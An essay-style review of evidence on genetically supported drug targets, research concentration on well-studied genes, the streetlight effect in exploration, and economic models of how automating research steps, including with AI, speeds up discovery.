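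The best test uses evidence collected before the outcome. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, took genetic evidence from 2013 and followed drugs' progress over the next five years. Evidence from single-gene diseases still predicted success. GWAS evidence did not clearly do so, and its estimated effect on moving from phase II to phase III was negative. When King and colleagues counted only signals closely tied to a damaging change in a protein, the GWAS effect was close to that of single-gene evidence. In Paterson's later, more encouraging data, genetic support raised the odds of approval 3.5-fold among drugs approved after 2015. But she used evidence gathered up to 2024, so her test was not truly prospective.

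The data also contain many errors. *Does genetic evidence really increase drug success by 2-3×?*, a 2026 critique, points out that Minikel and colleagues counted statins as three successes, one for each of three names for high cholesterol. Their similarity score treats melanoma and a rare adrenal tumour as matching diseases, but not stroke and brain ischaemia, which is the usual cause of stroke. They also ignored whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's activity, so a drug that blocks a protein counts as supported even if the genetics suggests patients need more of it.

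A reader replied that such errors should make the true ratio look smaller, because wrongly labelled pairings blur the difference between the two groups. That is true of random mistakes but not of duplicates, which count the same success several times. When Paterson counted each gene only once, the odds ratio fell from 3.25 to 2.79 overall, and from 6.72 to 2.71 for cancer. The advantage is therefore probably real, at around two- to threefold, but any single figure is less precise than it looks.

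### From a gene to a drug

The gene PCSK9 is the standard example of a drug target that came from genetics. In 2003 a French team found that mutations which make the PCSK9 protein overactive cause very high cholesterol in some families. Two years later, researchers in Texas found African Americans with broken copies of the gene and very low cholesterol. In 2006 the Texas team showed that such people had 88% less coronary heart disease. Scientists also found a healthy woman with no working copy, which suggested that blocking the protein would be safe. The first two PCSK9 drugs, alirocumab and evolocumab, reached the US market in 2015.

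PCSK9 came from studies of families and of people with extreme cholesterol levels, but a GWAS would also have pointed to it. Tsepilov and colleagues note that a common variant near the gene changes the odds of heart disease by only about 7%. The small effect of a common variant is therefore a poor guide to how well a drug might work.

BCL11A is a better example of what genome-wide scans can do. People with sickle cell disease have a faulty form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, but the fetal form they made before birth works well. In 2007 a genome-wide scan linked variants in BCL11A to how much fetal haemoglobin adults still make, and laboratory work soon showed that the gene shuts down fetal haemoglobin production. Casgevy, the first approved medicine based on CRISPR gene editing, switches BCL11A off in the cells that become red blood cells.

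| Step | PCSK9 (high cholesterol) | BCL11A (sickle cell disease) |
|---|---|---|
| First genetic finding | 2003 | 2007 |
| Evidence that less of the protein helps | 2005–2006 | 2008 |
| First patients treated | About 2010 | 2019 |
| First approval | 2015 | 2023 |
| Years from finding to approval | 12 | 16 |

Both were faster than usual. Minikel and colleagues cite an average of 13 years from a genetic discovery to the first human trial and 21 years to approval. Most GWAS findings are less than ten years old, so few drugs that started from one could have reached patients yet. Companies have also been slow to use these findings. By the end of 2022 they had taken only 1.1% of genetically supported gene-disease pairs into human trials, and their active programmes were about as likely to have genetic support as the ones they had dropped.

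### CRISPR screens

A GWAS looks at genetic differences that already exist between people. In a CRISPR screen, researchers make the differences themselves. They use gene editing to disable one gene in each of millions of cells, varying the gene from cell to cell, and grow the cells together for a few weeks. Each cell carries a short DNA sequence that identifies the gene it lost. If the cells missing a certain gene disappear, they needed that gene to survive. Researchers can also add a drug and see which missing genes make cells resistant to it.

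One such screen helped find a way to target BCL11A in red blood cells without harming other blood cells, which need the gene. In 2015 Matthew Canver and colleagues made cuts all along a stretch of DNA that switches on BCL11A only in developing red blood cells, and found a short section where a cut restored fetal haemoglobin. Casgevy cuts the same stretch of DNA.

In cancer, screens in 2019 showed that some tumours with faulty DNA repair die without the gene WRN, while other cells survive without it. Drug companies began testing WRN blockers in patients in 2023, much sooner after discovery than for most GWAS targets.

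Cells in a dish are still a poor substitute for a patient. Workman (2026) argues in *25 years after the human genome sequence* that many cancer drugs fail because researchers did not check the target thoroughly enough, and that it is not enough to show that blocking a target slightly slows the growth of cancer cells. Cell screens can also miss dangers to the whole body. Genes linked to many diseases are over-represented in trials stopped for safety, but Tsepilov and colleagues found that these genes are under-represented among those that cell-line screens mark as essential.

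### How many approved drugs rest on genetic evidence?

Estimates of the share of new drugs with genetic support range from about 17% to more than 60%, depending on what counts as support. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* (Felici, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives about 60% for drugs approved in the decade before 2022. The share with support before approval rose from 53% in 2013–2017 to 63% in 2018–2022. Broad counts like this can include evidence about a closely related disease or about a protein that interacts with the drug's target.

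Falaguera, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal trends in evidence supporting novel drug target discovery*, used a narrower measure. Of 433 human proteins that first became drug targets after 2000, 72 (17%) had evidence of a genetic association with the disease in question. Paterson's figures imply a similar share, about one in six of the approved pairings she studied. Falaguera and colleagues also found that the evidence usually appeared after approval until about 2015, and has tended to appear before it since.

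Far fewer drugs began with a genetic discovery. In 2023 Katerina Trajanoska and colleagues searched for approved treatments outside cancer whose targets came directly from inherited variants. They found 40, fewer than the number of new drugs the US regulator approves in an average year. Of these, 36 were for rare diseases and only four were for common ones, which are the main subject of GWAS.

Genomics has produced more for cancer, mostly through mutations that tumours acquire rather than variants that people inherit. Workman counts about 103 approved drugs that doctors match to the molecular features of a patient's tumour. In 2002, tumour sequencing revealed the BRAF mutations behind many melanomas, and the first drug against them, vemurafenib, followed nine years later. Even so, Workman estimates that 95% of cancer drugs that enter human trials fail.

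## Does cheap data widen or narrow what researchers look for?

Published research on genes has concentrated on a small share of them, although tools that cover every gene ought to draw researchers away from the few they already know. In 2001 the Human Genome Project, an international effort to read all human DNA, published its first draft, and by the mid-2000s biologists had a nearly complete list of about 20,000 genes that code for proteins. *A wealth of discovery built on the Human Genome Project* (Gates, Gysi and colleagues, 2021) traced what scientists did with the list and found that by 2017, 22% of papers on genes referred to 1% of the genes, and 3% of genes had never appeared in a paper.

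Research became more concentrated on a few genes after the Human Genome Project. The extreme case is TP53, which is altered in more than half of tumours and was the subject of 9,232 papers by 2017. The number of new papers on a gene each year was proportional to the number already published. At a rate of 10%, for example, a gene with 1,000 papers would gain 100 in a year and a gene with ten would gain one. Gates and colleagues think this happens because researchers who study a famous gene can more reliably get grants, tools and citations.

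Drugs are also concentrated, though not on the same genes. Approved drugs act on 2,149 proteins, about a tenth of the total. Of these drugs, 99 act on one protein, ADRA1A, but only 130 papers are about its gene.

Some of this concentration makes sense, because some genes matter more than others and many proteins have no place for a drug to bind. *Human genes* (Dunham 2018) describes how Stoeger and colleagues tried to separate importance from convenience. They predicted the number of papers on each of about 13,000 genes from 430 properties. Most of the predictive power came from 15 of these, including the gene's length and how much protein it makes, which affect how easy a gene is to study. Genes that seemed medically important did get more attention, but even after allowing for that, research was heavily concentrated on genes that were already well studied. The 16% of genes that had papers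 before 1991 accounted for 49% of the papers in 2015.

Researchers can still make surprising discoveries about genes they have studied for years. As a student, Dunham worked on C4, a set of immune system genes that biologists thought they understood well. Nearly 30 years later, another team showed that variation in C4 affects the risk of schizophrenia.

### How a decent result can stop a search

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows that even perfectly rational researchers can end up searching where it is easiest to look, like the man in an old joke who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

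In their model, several people choose among projects of low, medium or high value. Everybody knows how common each value is, but nobody knows at the start what a particular project is worth. In each of two periods, people choose in turn and can see what the others have picked. After the first period, everybody learns the value of every project that someone tried, so in the second they can stay where they are, move to a better project or try a new one. People who choose the same project all get its full value.

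One of their examples has five people and five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being low (worth 0), a 10% chance of being medium (worth 6) and a 20% chance of being high (worth 15). If nobody knows any project's value at the start, each person tries a different one and earns 3.6 on average in the first period. In the second, they all move to the best project found, which is worth about 11.0 on average. Each person therefore earns about 14.6 on average over the two periods, and the group finds a high project 67% of the time.

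Now suppose everybody learns at the start that one particular project is medium. Anyone can earn 12 by choosing it twice. Someone who tries an unknown project earns 2.4 less on average in the first period but has a 20% chance of earning 9 more in the second. That chance is worth only 1.8, so nobody explores. Everybody earns 12 instead of 14.6, and the group never finds a high project.

An explorer bears the whole cost but shares the benefit. If one person finds a high project, all five can move to it, so the chance is worth 9 to the group but only 1.8 to the explorer. News of a low project doesn't cause this problem, since it only tells people what to avoid. The effect also disappears if high projects are common enough that one person would gamble on finding one. If they are extremely rare, people still settle for the medium project, but the group loses nothing.

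### Rubies and diamonds

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model in December 2024 in an online experiment with 180 people, run from Vienna. Groups of five chose among five mountains, each hiding a topaz, a ruby or a diamond. In one example, these gems were worth 1, 6 and 11 respectively. Topazes turned up 60% of the time, and rubies and diamonds 20% each. In some rounds the players saw the gem behind one mountain before they started. The table covers the rounds in which any number of players could collect the same gem.

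| What players saw at the start | Share of unknown mountains explored | Groups that found a diamond, when there was one | Earnings, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 73% |
| A topaz | 89% | 100% | 75% |
| A ruby | 45% | 46% | 68% |
| A diamond | 3% | 100% | 99% |

Showing players a ruby cut the chance of finding a diamond by 56%, after adjusting for differences between sessions and prizes. Groups shown the ruby still found the diamond nearly half the time, although the model predicts that nobody would look past the ruby. Appetite for risk explains some of this, as the least cautious quarter of players were 17 percentage points more likely than the rest to try another mountain first.

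Competition weakened the effect, as the model predicts. When only three players could collect the same gem, showing a ruby lowered the chance of finding a diamond by about 24 percentage points, but the sample was small and the result is only marginally significant. When only the first player could collect, showing a ruby made no difference.

### Genes found too early

The history of two rare inherited diseases resembles the game. In 1982 researchers found a moderate link between Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of "good" cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. They concentrated on that gene and didn't find the real cause, mutations in ABCA1, until 1999. For Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, the early candidates were all weak. Researchers searched more widely and found the responsible gene, APC, in 1991, eight years before the Tangier discovery, although the two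 diseases had received a similar number of papers.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested whether the pattern is general using DisGeNET, a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. They treated the top 10% of scores as breakthroughs and the next 30% as medium. They compared diseases whose highest-scoring gene by 2000 was medium with diseases whose highest-scoring gene was low.

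In the paper's introduction, which covers 3,864 diseases, finding a medium gene early made a later breakthrough 16 percentage points less likely and delayed it by 2.8 years. The main tables cover 4,760 diseases and give smaller effects of 10.5 points and 1.7 years. The harm was greatest in diseases that few scientists studied, and there was no clear effect on the chance of a breakthrough where many did. After a medium find, researchers explored about a quarter fewer new genes each year, relative to the number of papers.

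Diseases with a medium gene might simply be harder. To account for this, the team used the fact that many human genes have a counterpart in laboratory mice, which makes them cheaper to study. Such genes enter the literature 2.6 years earlier on average. If many of a disease's candidate genes with a mouse counterpart are medium, researchers are likely to come across a medium gene first because it is convenient to study. For Tangier disease, 7 of 27 such candidates were medium, and for Gardner syndrome, 2 of 23. By this method, an early medium gene lowers the chance of a breakthrough by 60 percentage points and delays it by 15.9 years.

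Those figures are probably too high. In this calculation, the comparison group includes diseases whose breakthrough came before 2000, so diseases with only a medium gene look worse partly because of how the groups were defined. DisGeNET scores also rise with evidence from mice and with the number of papers on a gene-disease pairing, so they partly reflect how convenient and popular a gene was to study. When the team redid the simpler comparison with scores from 2015, the effect on breakthroughs shrank to 4.9 points.

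Another concern is that some diseases have no high-value gene to find. The team therefore looked only at diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019, and an early medium-value gene was still associated with a longer delay. The experiment is good evidence that the mechanism is real. It probably operates in genetics too, but the size of its effect there is uncertain.

### Maps of cancer genes

Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend "floodlights", meaning data that cover a whole field instead of a few parts of it, and name the Human Genome Project as an example. But researchers' attention became more concentrated after that project, probably because a list of genes contains almost no information about which ones are worth studying. Later maps supplied some of that information.

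*Charted Territory* (Kao 2023) studied 168 large projects that catalogued the mutations in tumours. In 2011, for example, the Cancer Genome Atlas published a map of ovarian cancer that linked the disease to mutations in the BRCA genes. Companies were already testing drugs called PARP inhibitors on breast cancers with BRCA mutations, so the map suggested that the same drugs might help women with ovarian cancer.

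For every pairing of a gene and a cancer between 2004 and 2016, Kao compared the number of phase II trials before and after a mapping project reported a mutation. Pairings without a new report served as the control. The maps raised the number of trials by 46% overall and the number by private companies by 66%. Reports of mutations that drive a tumour's growth had a larger effect than reports of harmless ones. Companies with a map were also more likely to continue with promising drugs and drop the others. Kao roughly estimates that a $2 billion mapping effort leads to four additional cancer drugs.

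The search may have broadened less than the 66% increase suggests. The increase came disproportionately from drugs that companies had already tested or sold for another disease, so the maps may have widened the uses of known drugs more than the range of targets. Kao also compares genes within the same cancer, so if companies funded some of the new trials by dropping work on other genes, part of the increase is work moved from those genes.

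### Companies and false leads

Genome-wide association studies can widen the search because they cover every gene. In *Finding Diamonds in the Rough*, Tranchero (2023) found that after such a study linked a gene to a disease, the number of patent applications from drug companies on that pairing more than doubled.

The average paper in Tranchero's data reported 14 new links, and he classes 12 of them as false because later, larger studies did not confirm them. That failure rate is surprisingly high given the strict significance threshold, so some of the 12 may be real links that later studies missed or assigned to a neighbouring gene. Over a third of the patent applications involved links he classes as false, and these led to no new drugs or highly cited patents.

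Companies did much better than chance, however. If they had chosen links at random, about 86% of their patents would have gone to false ones. Companies that had already published research on the gene, often in connection with another disease, applied for fewer patents and chose better targets. Companies without that background responded more strongly to the new data and were more likely to pursue false links. Tranchero concludes that knowledge of a field becomes more valuable when predictions are easy to produce, because someone has to decide which ones to believe. The new data widened these companies' search, but only those with relevant knowledge benefited much.

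### A games sensor in the laboratory

Microsoft's Kinect, a video game sensor, offers a rare chance to see what happens when a research task suddenly becomes easier. Launched in November 2010, it let people control the Xbox console by moving their bodies. It cost $150, while the depth-sensing cameras used in laboratories cost $10,000 to $20,000. It also did much of the image processing for which researchers tracking movement had been writing complex software. Microsoft at first opposed any modification, but within a week a Spanish student had released a free driver that let Kinect work with ordinary computers, and scientists began using the sensor.

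Nobody had planned Kinect as a research tool, so its launch was close to a natural experiment. Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, compared computer science and electrical engineering publications from the four years before the launch with those from the four years after. They matched each motion-sensing researcher with others who did not work on motion sensing but had a similar record of papers, co-authors and topics. To measure breadth, they used software to sort the abstracts into about 50 topics.

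| Change relative to matched researchers | Already worked on motion sensing | Started after the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | +9% | +65% |
| Papers per year, leaving out those on motion sensing | – | +36% |
| Topics covered per year | +8% | +65% |
| New topics compared with the year before | +7% | +66% |

The specialists published slightly more after automation, and on slightly more subjects, even though it could have made them redundant. One of them adapted image-recognition methods to diagnose malaria and identify tumours. One newcomer, who had worked on sound waves, began combining audio and video to detect seizures in infants. Citations rose about as much as papers, so the extra papers do not seem to have been worse.

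The results for the specialists are more trustworthy than those for the newcomers. Furman and Teodoridis identified the specialists by what they had published before Kinect's launch, but identified the newcomers by the fact that they published on motion sensing after it. The newcomers are therefore people who went on to do something new, and they might have become more productive and varied without Kinect. The low price may also have attracted some of them on its own.

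There is better evidence that outsiders began working on motion sensing. Among authors publishing in these fields for the first time, the share with a paper on the topic rose from 1.0% in 2010 to 2.5% in 2014.

### AI and the spread of topics

The largest study of how AI affects scientists' choice of topics suggests instead that AI narrows it. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, trained a language model to recognise papers that use AI and applied it to 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. They also began leading projects 1.37 years earlier.

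To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where similar papers lie close together. They then took samples of papers and measured how far the most distant one lay from the centre. This distance was 4.63% smaller for papers that use AI than for papers that don't. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI work, which suggests that they crowd around a popular result without building on each other. The amount of available data mattered a lot in explaining why AI was more common in some areas, while funding and a topic's earlier impact made little difference.

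*When AI Meets Science* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a simpler method. It reports that in most fields, the five most common topics make up a share of the papers that use AI about 20 percentage points higher than their share of the rest. Papers that use other research methods show no such gap.

Neither result shows that science as a whole has narrowed. Both compare papers that use AI with papers that don't, and Hao and colleagues identified AI use in only 0.75% of their sample. If AI papers add to existing work instead of replacing it, science can cover as many topics as before. They narrow it only if they draw people away from other topics. That is plausible given the rewards, but the comparison cannot establish it. The distance measure may also exaggerate how similar AI papers are, since their abstracts share a technical vocabulary.

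The advantage for individual scientists is uncertain too. In a December 2024 version of their paper, Hao and colleagues estimated that scientists who used AI published 67% more papers, far below the later threefold figure, so the estimate depends heavily on method. Productive scientists may also be quicker to adopt AI. The advantage remained when the team compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

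These data are of little use for judging current systems, because the most common methods in them include support vector machines and principal component analysis, which are older statistical techniques for finding patterns in existing data. That may partly explain why scientists used AI most where data were plentiful. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) finds weak evidence of widening instead. In subfields that had used more AI, contributors' range of expertise grew slightly more than in those that had used less, though the estimate is compatible with no difference.

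### When the search widens

Whether cheap data narrow or widen a search seems to depend mostly on how many candidates they cover. Data narrow a search when they pick out a few decent candidates and give no information about the others, as with the ruby and APOA1. They can widen it when they give some information about the value of every candidate, including unpopular ones. AlphaFold's predicted structures do this, and basic research did rise on the proteins that had lacked a usable structure. Stoeger's team found something similar on a small scale in single-gene studies, which tend to choose less familiar genes when they cite genome-wide data.

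If scientists get nearly full credit for following up someone else's discovery, few have a reason to take the first risk. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite evidence that a follow-up project earns about 79% as many citations as the original, which is closer to the version of the game in which everyone can collect the ruby. More competition encourages exploration, and withholding information might too. Hoelzemann and colleagues point to companies that keep early results within a small team so that other teams don't all settle on the same idea.

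A cheap tool also widens the search when it replaces skills that used to keep outsiders away, as Kinect did. But the newcomers need a way to recognise bad leads. Kinect gave them usable measurements straight away, whereas a genetic link is only a prediction, and companies that knew little about the gene wasted more of their money.

A wider search is not always better. Hao and colleagues accept that crowding can help scientists replicate results and turn them into practical solutions. *Bridging Distant Ideas* summarises models by Gans in which AI capable enough to push scientists into distant areas can slow economic growth, because the new knowledge is spread too thinly.

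## How much can automating one step speed up the whole process?

Suppose a project takes ten months, four of which go on testing candidates, and a robot makes the testing eight times as fast. The four months shrink to half a month and the project takes six and a half months, so it runs 1.54 times as fast. In general, if a step takes a share s of the time and a machine makes it k times as fast, the project takes (1 − s) + s/k of its old time, and its speed rises by a factor of

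1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

As k grows, s/k approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − s). In the example, the whole process speeds up by at most a factor of 1.67, even if testing becomes instant. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors.

### Drug discovery under the formula

The formula works for money as well as time. The Century of Biology cites a figure of 7% for the share of a drug's direct cost that goes to laboratory and animal work. If machines did all of that work for free, the same budget would pay for only 1/0.93, or about 1.08, times as many drugs.

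The possible saving in time is larger. If everything before the first human trial happened overnight, eight of the average 21 years from genetic discovery to approval would remain, and the process would be 2.6 times as fast. For some of the 13 years before the trial, no company has taken up the discovery, so laboratory automation could save only part of that time. Still, early research takes much of the time but little of the money, so automating it could get a drug approved years sooner without making it much cheaper.

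These figures do not separate screening from lead optimisation, the work of turning a hit into a drug candidate. The next table uses an invented 12-year project to show how the two differ.

| What the company speeds up | Years it takes now | Speed-up of the project if ten times as fast | If instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 1 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Lead optimisation and animal tests | 4 | 1.43 | 1.50 |
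| Everything before human trials | 5 | 1.60 | 1.71 |
| Human trials and approval | 7 | 2.11 | 2.40 |

Once screening is ten times as fast, speeding it up further would gain almost nothing. Doubling the speed of trials and approval would make the project 1.41 times as fast, far more than instant screening would.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula holds every other step fixed, but automation often changes them too. If the screening staff in the invented project join the chemists and cut lead optimisation from four years to three, the project takes ten years instead of eleven, and the speed-up rises from 1.09 to 1.2.

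A bigger omission is the quality of the candidates the automated step passes on. If better screening raised the share of drugs that succeed in trials from 10% to 15%, the same number of trials would yield 50% more drugs, even though screening is a tiny part of the cost. Drugs backed by genetic evidence are 2.6 times as likely to succeed in human trials, a far larger gain than the 8% that free laboratory work would bring. But in Scannell and Bosley's model, a faster test can leave a company with worse candidates if it predicts less well.

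Automation also makes new projects possible. If a physicist spends a tenth of her time on algebra, an algebra program could speed up her current work by at most 11%. But she spends so little time on algebra partly because she avoids problems that need more. A calculation that required 500 years of algebra and five years of other work would have an s of 99% and a ceiling of 101, and before computers nobody would have started it. The five-loop calculation of the electron's magnetism, with its 31 million lines of code, was a project of this kind.

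### Replacing one kind of work with another

Researchers can sometimes do more of a cheap step and less of an expensive one. Economists measure how easily they can make this switch with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose a laboratory uses experiments and data analysis, and analysis becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments. If the laboratory responds by using 0.5% more analysis per experiment, σ is 0.5. If it always needs exactly one analysis per experiment, σ is 0.

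Now suppose the laboratory spends half its budget on each, and AI multiplies the amount of analysis by k while the number of experiments stays the same. In the standard model, its output of discoveries rises by a factor of

[½ + ½·k^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

At σ = 1 the formula itself breaks down, but as σ approaches 1 the result approaches √k.

| Elasticity σ | Ten times the analysis | A hundred times | Unlimited analysis |
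|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

The row for σ = 0.5 gives the same numbers as the speed-up formula with s equal to one half. Better analysis can speed up the whole process without limit unless σ is below 1, so much of the disagreement about automated research is about σ. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* uses the same two tasks as an example. If scientists could make as many discoveries with far fewer experiments and far more analysis, machines that could only analyse would be nearly as good as machines that could do everything. Clancy thinks scientists could not make that substitution in a large part of research.

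Agrawal and colleagues make a more optimistic assumption in their 2026 chapter. They multiply the productivities of their four stages of research, so a tenfold gain in design alone makes science ten times as productive. They also warn that experiments and clinical trials may hold back the total for a long time. That warning is hard to reconcile with multiplication and fits a σ below 1 better.

### More combinations than anyone can test

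In Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth*, new ideas depend on two inputs, possible ideas and the resources to develop them. Any two existing ideas can be combined into a possible new one, so A ideas give A(A − 1)/2 pairs. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example starting with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of those are any good, researchers gain 49 new ideas, and the resulting 149 ideas offer 6,076 untried pairs. Growth looks unremarkable for several rounds, but there are about 1.6 million untried pairs in the sixth round and 153 million in the seventh.

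If each pair costs $1 million to test, the entire US GDP of 2020, $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests a year. That would easily cover the sixth round but only about a seventh of the next. From then on, progress depends on how much people can spend on testing, and the number of possible ideas hardly matters.

In *Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006), researchers divide a budget R equally among H untried combinations of ideas. If π(R/H) is the chance that a combination succeeds with its share of the money, the number of new ideas is H × π(R/H). When H is very large, each share is small, and the chance of success is roughly proportional to it. Doubling H then roughly halves each combination's chance, so the number of new ideas stays about the same.

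As an illustration, suppose the chance of success is x/(1 + x) when a combination gets x million dollars.

| Untried combinations | New ideas from $100 million | New ideas from $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 167 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 196 |

When there are only ten combinations, extra combinations are very valuable and extra money is nearly useless, but the reverse is true when there are 10,000. Combinatorial chemistry multiplied the number of combinations, so under this model it could help only while compounds were scarce.

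Weitzman's model treats all untried combinations as equally promising. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) lets them differ in quality, and progress means finding one better than the best so far. If quality follows a bell curve, beating a record one standard deviation above average takes about six tries, and beating a record five standard deviations above average takes more than three million. The number of combinations can grow fast enough to offset this and keep the economy growing steadily. But *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* notes that this works only if people can sort through the combinations at almost no cost and spend money only on the promising ones. If evaluating each one costs something, progress slows.

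### Testing in a better order

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models how a company sorts candidates for testing. A predictive model, which could be a program or a chemist's intuition, gives every candidate a probability of success. The company tests the candidates most likely to succeed first, and stops at the first success or when the next candidate's expected value is less than the cost of a test.

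Suppose a success is worth $100 million and each test costs $10 million, so a candidate is worth testing if its chance of success is at least 10%. Of five candidates, one on average is good. A poor predictor gives each a 20% chance, while a better one gives them 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5%.

| | Poor predictor | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates worth testing | 5 | 3 |
| Chance of finding a success | 67% | 71% |
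| Average number of tests | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Expected profit | $34 million | $54 million |

The better predictor makes success more likely with half the testing. Agrawal and colleagues call this "better, faster, cheaper" innovation and show that it occurs whenever the cumulative chance of success is higher at every point down the list. Better prediction can also lead a company to run more tests, if it reveals candidates that had not seemed worth the cost of testing.

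The speedup from better prediction is also limited, because even a perfect predictor leaves one test to run. In the example, it could cut the average from 3.4 tests to one, but if that test is a seven-year clinical trial, the company still has to wait seven years.

Slow tests also reduce the benefit of a good ranking. A company that cannot wait seven years between candidates has to test several at once and pay for all of them. With the poor predictor, it would test four together, spend $40 million for a 59% chance of success, and expect a profit of $19 million, instead of $34 million from testing one at a time. Fast tests let a company learn from each result and stop early. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a laboratory can settle into slow tests in parallel or fast tests in sequence, and that better prediction may not be enough to move it from one to the other. They compare the problem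 to electric power, which raised productivity substantially only after factories changed their layout.

A few laboratories already test quickly and in sequence. *Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) describes Adam, a robot that chose and ran its own experiments to work out which yeast genes code for certain enzymes. Its successor, Eve, looks for drugs, and its most significant finding was that triclosan, an ingredient of some toothpastes, may help against malaria. Eve outperformed standard screening, but it speeds up only the early search. The paper also calls data collection a significant bottleneck in science and notes that physical tasks, such as invasive brain recordings, can be harder to automate than thinking.

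### The weak-links argument

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. In their model, all tasks are essential and σ is 0.3, so output depends mostly on the tasks that people do worst or slowest, the "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, show that if machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, output would rise by a factor of

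(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software is about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%. Automating all the work that people do at a computer, estimated at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth, even if the automation were infinitely productive. Both results depend heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Automating computer work would raise output by 50% if σ were 0.5, and would more than triple it if σ were 0.75.

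Jones and Tonetti's evidence for a low σ includes the share of national income that goes to owners of computers, which fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% while computing power grew enormously. If machines could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have bought so much cheap computing that this share rose. Studies of how easily businesses replace workers with equipment in general also give values of σ below 1, mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. However, Jones and Tonetti do not estimate σ for the steps of research, and it may differ between fields.

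They also estimate how much automation contributed to past growth. Total factor productivity growth, the growth that remains after allowing for extra workers and equipment, averaged 1.2% a year in US private business between 1950 and 2023. Over that period, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. About 35% of income went to machines, so their faster improvement added about 0.35 × 3.6, or 1.3 points a year, slightly more than all of the productivity growth.

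Businesses got this benefit because they kept giving machines new tasks. The share of tasks that machines did rose from about a third in 1950 to about four fifths in 2023. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if the share had stayed at its 1950 level, at least 87% of the productivity growth would not have happened. Machines would have kept getting better at the same tasks, but those tasks would have mattered less and less.

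The 87% estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. If tasks moved to machines at half the rate it reported, the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the share of growth lost is 57%. Jones and Tonetti describe the numbers as preliminary. The qualitative result, that improving the same machines brings diminishing returns, is much more robust because it holds for any σ below 1.

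### What if machines do everything?

The usual reply to the weak-links argument is that it applies only while some tasks remain unautomated, and Jones and Tonetti accept this. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, making 95% of tasks infinitely productive through automation would raise output 3.6-fold, and doing the same for 99% would raise it about sevenfold. If all tasks were automated this way, output would have no upper limit.

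Clancy explains why the last tasks matter so much with a simplified version of a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In this version, everyone works on inventions, each advance takes twice as much effort as the one before, and the population doubles every century, so without machines there is one advance per century. Now machines take over 2.3% of the remaining human tasks every year, and the people who did them move to the tasks that are left. Together with population growth, this raises the effort going into each of those tasks by 3% a year. The effort doubles in 23 years, so there is an advance every 23 years. The pace is the same whether machines do 1% of the tasks or 99%, because it depends on how fast they take over new ones.

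If machines do all the tasks, advances no longer come at a constant pace. Suppose each advance makes the economy rich enough to build ten times as many machines, while the next advance needs only twice as much effort. Then each advance takes a fifth as long as the one before. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, all machines improve as quickly as those of the computer industry, and growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. If no task is permanently reserved for people in that scenario, income in the model becomes infinite before 2060.

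Optimists mostly disagree with Jones about when automation will come. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects it earlier and therefore predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take bottlenecks.

Full automation is hard to achieve in research because some steps are slow for reasons other than a shortage of labour. It takes at least five years to learn whether a cancer drug keeps patients alive for five years, a wait that has no equivalent in mathematics. Machines could shorten the wait only by finding something quicker to measure that predicts survival well, which is a form of substitution.

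### The step that limited each technology

| Technology | What became fast | What then set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Screening with combinatorial chemistry | Making and testing compounds | Finding compounds and targets that would work in patients, then running trials |
| Genome-wide association | Linking variants to diseases | Finding the gene responsible and turning it into a drug |
| Computer algebra | Calculation | Deciding what to calculate, and sometimes measurement |
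| Automated theorem provers | Drawing inferences | Choosing promising inferences and worthwhile theorems |

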